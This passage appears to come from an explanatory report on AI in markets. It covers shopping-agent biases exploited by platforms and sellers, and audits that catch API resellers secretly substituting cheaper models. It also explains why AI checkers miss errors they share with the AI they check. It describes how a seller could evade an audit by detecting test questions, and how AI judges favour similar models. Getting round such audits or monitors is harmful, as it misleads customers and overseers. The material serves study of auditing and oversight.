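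Suppose a customer values a premium product at 100 and a basic one at 40, and the store charges 62 and 30. The quality difference stands out, so the customer buys the premium product and gains 38. Now suppose the assistant instead shows the premium product at 60 next to a middle product that the customer values at 80 and that costs 45. The price difference now stands out. If the customer therefore discounts quality by 30%, the middle product seems to offer a gain of 11, against 10 for the premium product. The customer buys the middle product, and the actual gain is 35, which is 3 less than before, even though the premium product became cheaper.

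Guo and colleagues give no single figure for the size of this effect. An assistant can lower or raise prices depending on which products the store carries, and some product combinations benefit both the store and customers as a group. An agent that chooses for the customer avoids the misleading comparison, but it can also raise prices.

Sellers may learn to exploit the agents' biases. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform that ranks products, six sellers that write the descriptions and pay for prominence, and an AI shopping agent that favors products near the top of a list. When the platform and sellers both learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, consumer surplus (the quality customers received minus the price) fell by 37.1%. It fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned, but rose by 9.6% when only the sellers did. In that last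 case the ranking was honest and the better sellers could afford more promotion, which steered the agent towards good products.

In this simulation, the platform gained from selling prominence, while customers lost and the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. However, the agent's biases were fixed, and Affonso based them on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the harm came from the agent's preference for the top of the list, so an agent that shuffled the list before reading it could avoid much of that harm.

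In all three studies, the agent could observe the fees or the quality of the products. An agent choosing health insurance has a harder job because the contract does not show how the company will treat a claim. To learn that, someone has to test the seller or collect results from its customers.

### Auditing AI models sold by resellers

Buyers can run such tests when the product is an AI model. Many companies and researchers use AI models through resellers. These customers pay for a named model but receive only text, so a reseller can save money by secretly sending their requests to a cheaper model.

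Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from the seller and one from a trusted copy of the model. They score how similar any two replies are, for example by counting the positions at which their characters match, and calculate

difference = similarity within set 1 + similarity within set 2 − 2 × similarity between the sets

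where each similarity is an average over pairs of replies. If the same model wrote both sets, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger value is suspicious, the tester can shuffle the replies between the sets many times and see how often chance produces a value as large.

With about ten replies per prompt, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting a changed model. In summer 2024, it found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave replies that did not match the original model's. A mismatch doesn't prove worse quality, since a service may have compressed the model or added a hidden watermark.

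Later audits found more serious discrepancies. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers, which often serve customers in countries where the official services are unavailable. They tested eight models at each of three resellers by comparing replies with the known "fingerprints" of many models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies matched a different model from the one advertised. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

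False positives alone can't explain the 11 mismatches. In trials where the researchers knew the true model, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time, which would mean about one false positive in 24 tests. But four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model in the same family, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the customer got a worse model.

The opposite error, in which a degraded service passes, is more worrying. All three resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test, which checks only the model's identity, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supplied the real model but reduced the time it spent thinking.

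*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audited ten commercial resellers with a different set of questions. The audit software identified 97% of replies from the official GPT-5 service as GPT-5. Of the nine resellers that offered the model, five had at least 89% of their replies identified as GPT-5, but the worst had 13%. One reseller with a good result for GPT-5 charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its own published prices implied.

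A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model only some of the time is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely that model would be to write each reply, compared with its normal output. Honest sellers use different settings, which make all replies more or less likely, so the test first adjusts for a shift in the whole batch. It then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations less likely than expected.

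An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 and takes a few minutes of computing. Across 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. The table shows its chance of catching a seller that advertises the model Qwen3.8-27B, under ordinary settings.

| What the seller substitutes | In 10% of replies | In 25% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
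| A smaller model from the same family | 99% | 100% |
| The previous version, hosted by another company | 69% | 98% |
| The previous version, hosted by its developer | 0% | 7% |

The test almost never detects one substitute that writes very much like the advertised model. When the replies are similar, the customer may lose little, but this isn't always true. Zhang and colleagues found that the small model behind one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" scored within two percentage points of the real GPT-4o-mini on science questions. On a harder mathematics test, it scored 3%, while the real model scored 14%.

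*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a seller could evade an audit by recognizing unusual test questions and sending only those to the real model, which is a reason to test with ordinary requests. In a stricter method, described in *DiFR* (2025), the seller and the tester use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The replies should then be almost identical, but this requires the seller's cooperation.

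These audits are cheap because the tester has a trusted model for comparison and can ask it as many questions as needed. There is no equivalent to compare against when checking a broadband company's support or an insurer's treatment of a particular patient.

Buyers also have to run the tests. Zhang and colleagues found 187 research papers that had used unofficial resellers, although researchers should be better than most buyers at checking what they bought. Across the 24 cases, a higher price did not predict a smaller loss of accuracy, though a moderate relationship could easily go undetected in so few cases. Websites that test resellers have begun to appear, and some sellers now display "model verification passed" badges that customers can't verify.

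### When the checker makes the same mistakes

AI can also check AI. Catalini and colleagues accept that this will become very cheap, but they argue that it creates false confidence because the checker may have the same blind spots as the worker. In their model, AI checking multiplies the rate at which AI departs from people's intentions by a penalty much larger than 1, which they assume rather than estimate.

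Suppose an AI support system gives a wrong answer in 10% of cases. A checker that catches 90% of the errors leaves 1% of cases wrong and unnoticed. If the checker shares the system's blind spots and so catches only 40% of the errors, it leaves 6%.

There is good evidence that AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not show which one was right.

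Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, whereas three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

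Buying the checker from another company may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that the errors of AI judges from different providers are about as correlated as those from the same provider. Better models may not solve it either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

Even a different type of AI judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized judging model, though some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who set the standard. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges also tend to favor models that resemble themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. A firm that uses an AI judge to choose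 its support system may therefore pick one whose mistakes the judge is likely to miss.

Most of these studies measure how often models give the same wrong answer or judgment, not how often one model misses another's errors in real work. They make a penalty above 1 very plausible but don't establish its size for customer service or insurance claims.

A flawed checker can still be better than the realistic alternative. If 10% of a firm's chats contain an error, and supervisors read 2% of chats and correct every error they find, 9.8% of chats still contain an error. An AI checker that reads every chat but catches only 40% of errors leaves errors in 6% of chats. The firm would be wrong to assume that only 1% still had errors.

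It could find out by having people review 500 of the chats that the checker passed. They would find about 31 errors if the checker catches 40%, and about 5 if it catches 90%. Measuring how much the checker misses takes people far fewer hours than checking all the work.

A checker is also more independent if it has information that the worker lacked. A checker with network data can detect that a customer's connection is still down, even if it would otherwise have made the same wrong diagnosis as the system that closed the case. An insurer has no equivalent record for a patient it sent home early, because nobody can observe how well she would have recovered in the nursing facility.
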